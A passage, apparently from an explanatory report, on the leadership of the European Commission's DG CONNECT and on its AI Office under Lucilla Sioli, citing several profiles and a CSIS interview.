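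Viola is still Director-General in 2026 and spoke in that role at the DLD conference in Munich, according to DLD's *Roberto Viola*. Skordas is still a deputy, and the OECD's *Renate Nikolay* also lists Nikolay as a Deputy Director-General in 2025. Neither profile explains how Skordas and Nikolay divide the work that Rouhana once oversaw.

The department's work on AI has grown a good deal since then. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, DG CONNECT now enforces the EU's AI rules as well as funding the technology. Most of this work belongs to the AI Office, which Sioli directs within DG CONNECT. In *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, an interview with the US think tank CSIS, she said at least three or four of the office's six units work on developing policy and funding research.
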